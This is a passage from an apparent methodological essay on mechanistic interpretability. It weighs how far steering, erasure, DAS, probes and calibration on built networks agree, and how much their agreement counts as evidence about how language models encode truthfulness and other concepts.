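They then ran DAS with subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions, training each so that swapping it between a correct and an incorrect example would flip the prediction. The score peaked at one dimension in GPT-2 Large, at three in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and at five in GPT-2 Small.

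Cho and colleagues argue that researchers often cite steering, erasure and DAS as evidence for the same conclusion, although each supports a different claim. Steering shows that a direction affects the output, but not how many other directions do. Erasure shows that the direction is necessary for detection, but it can't show how many dimensions are involved, because in theory removing a single direction is enough to stop linear probes from detecting any binary property. In their view, only DAS puts a limit on the number of dimensions, because only DAS tests each possible number separately.

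The erasure result measures what a probe can read, so it doesn't show that the model depends on the direction. In the three-unit network, removing the component along (1, 0, 1) turns (x, 0, x) into (0, 0, 0), so no probe can recover x. The same would happen if the output weights were all zero and the network's output didn't depend on x. To show that the model depends on the information, the researchers would have to erase it and check whether the model's answers change.

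The DAS result limits how many dimensions it takes to flip a prediction, which may be fewer than the variable occupies. Suppose a model stores the day of the week as a point on a circle and has to classify it as a weekday or weekend. Changing one direction might be enough to flip the answer, although the variable occupies two dimensions. Cho and colleagues also report DAS results on the same detection scale as their probes, not as the share of the model's answers that changed. The slightly lower scores at 32 dimensions may mean only that a larger subspace is harder to learn from the same examples.

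The steering result is the most direct evidence about behaviour. It is also evidence against the rival label that Yu and colleagues proposed for a similar vector, "towards the answer the model already prefers". TruthfulQA is weighted towards questions on which models prefer a wrong answer, so steering towards the preferred answer should have increased errors, but errors fell.

### How independent are the methods?

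Agreement between methods counts for more when they are unlikely to make the same mistake. The probability that two methods are both wrong is

P(A wrong) × P(B wrong | A wrong).

Suppose two methods, A and B, each wrongly report a direction 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1 per cent of the time. But if B repeats nine in ten of A's errors, both will be wrong 9 per cent of the time, so requiring B to agree with A barely lowers the error rate.

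In this study, steering, erasure and DAS all used labels from TruthfulQA, and all three assume that correctness lies in a linear subspace. If the labels also correlate with some other property of the answers, all three methods may detect that property and give matching results.

Cho and colleagues' results show that this danger is real. They trained a second probe on HaluEval, another set of correct and incorrect answers, and it separated correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly, scoring 0.99. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, so they ranked incorrect answers above correct ones more often than not. Applying more methods to TruthfulQA would not have revealed this failure. Training on several datasets together helped some models a great deal. Qwen2-7B's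 average score on three other datasets rose from 0.660 to 0.905, but GPT-2 Small stayed at chance.

Agreement between methods is more informative when they rest on different assumptions. Joshi and colleagues list some of these assumptions. Patching assumes that the patch does not activate a dormant route. Work with sparse autoencoders assumes that features do not divide into simpler ones and that the autoencoder has captured all the features that matter. Causal abstraction assumes that the match between activations and algorithm still holds after an intervention. A probe's accuracy depends on none of these, so a probe and a patch can check each other in some respects even when they use the same labels.

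In RAVEL, all five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. The methods had different training objectives, and the probe's did not involve the model's output at all, so the shared difficulty is unlikely to be an artefact of one objective. Facts about the world might explain the trouble with the first pair, since knowing a country usually tells you the language. They explain the second less well, because latitude and longitude are only weakly related, though both are numbers in the same format. But all five methods used the same model, the same places in it and the same intervention test, so an error in any of these would affect them all.

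Two methods could both steer a model successfully and still disagree about where it stores a concept, so similar effects are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. *SteerCheck* (2026) compared 960 directions with a steering vector, scaling each intervention so that it changed the model's output by the same overall amount. Increasing a direction's cosine similarity with the steering vector from 0 to 0.30 added 44 percentage points of that vector's effect, and going from 0.30 to 1 added only 27 more. Two directions with a similarity of 0.30 are more than 70 degrees apart.

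Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a review of probing on a project website, recommends applying several methods to several concepts. Different methods should agree about the same concept, and each method should give different answers for different concepts. The review finds that probing studies almost always lack both checks. It suggests using DAS and an analysis of the network's weights to confirm a probe's result. Analyzing the weights is the more independent check, because DAS usually needs the same labels as the probe. Makelov and colleagues did something closer to the weight analysis when they examined which attention heads wrote to their residual-stream direction and which read from it.

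### From built networks to ordinary ones

A method that works on a network built around an algorithm may still fail on a language model. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) raises this objection to Tracr, because findings from compiled transformers may not carry over to naturally trained ones. They carry over only if both kinds of network encode information in similar ways, which is another theoretical assumption.

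Researchers sometimes train "model organisms", models with a deliberate quirk, to test whether interpretability methods can detect it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that, even for the same quirk, the result depends strongly on how the model acquired it. A method could pass or fail a calibration test because of how researchers trained the test network.

Calibration can still be useful, because the assumption that the networks are similar is usually different from the theory under test. Suppose a researcher uses DAS to test whether a model stores grammatical number in layer 8, and assumes that DAS works on this model as it did on a network built with known variables. That assumption is about the method, not about grammatical number or layer 8. It may be false, but it doesn't guarantee that DAS will find number in that layer. Kosso requires this kind of independence, and scientists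 rely on it whenever they calibrate an instrument on one material and use it on another.

The reply fails when the theory under test is about how networks encode information in general. If researchers calibrate DAS on networks that store their variables along directions, then cite its success on a language model as evidence that language models do the same, they have assumed their conclusion. A network that stored its variables non-linearly, like the recurrent networks that encode position as an order of magnitude, would be a better test case because researchers could see what results DAS gives when the linear hypothesis is false.

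Interpreting a failed calibration requires a weaker assumption. The score of 0.28 on the built network refutes the general claim that patching each connection recovers a circuit, even if the method works well on GPT-2.

Researchers can also measure how much the assumption matters, as the particle physicists in Ritson and Staley's study did with theirs. Interpretability researchers could build the same algorithm into many networks, using different training procedures and encodings, and report how much each method's score varies. The more a method's score varied, the less trust it would deserve on a language model, and the wider the error bars its results would need.
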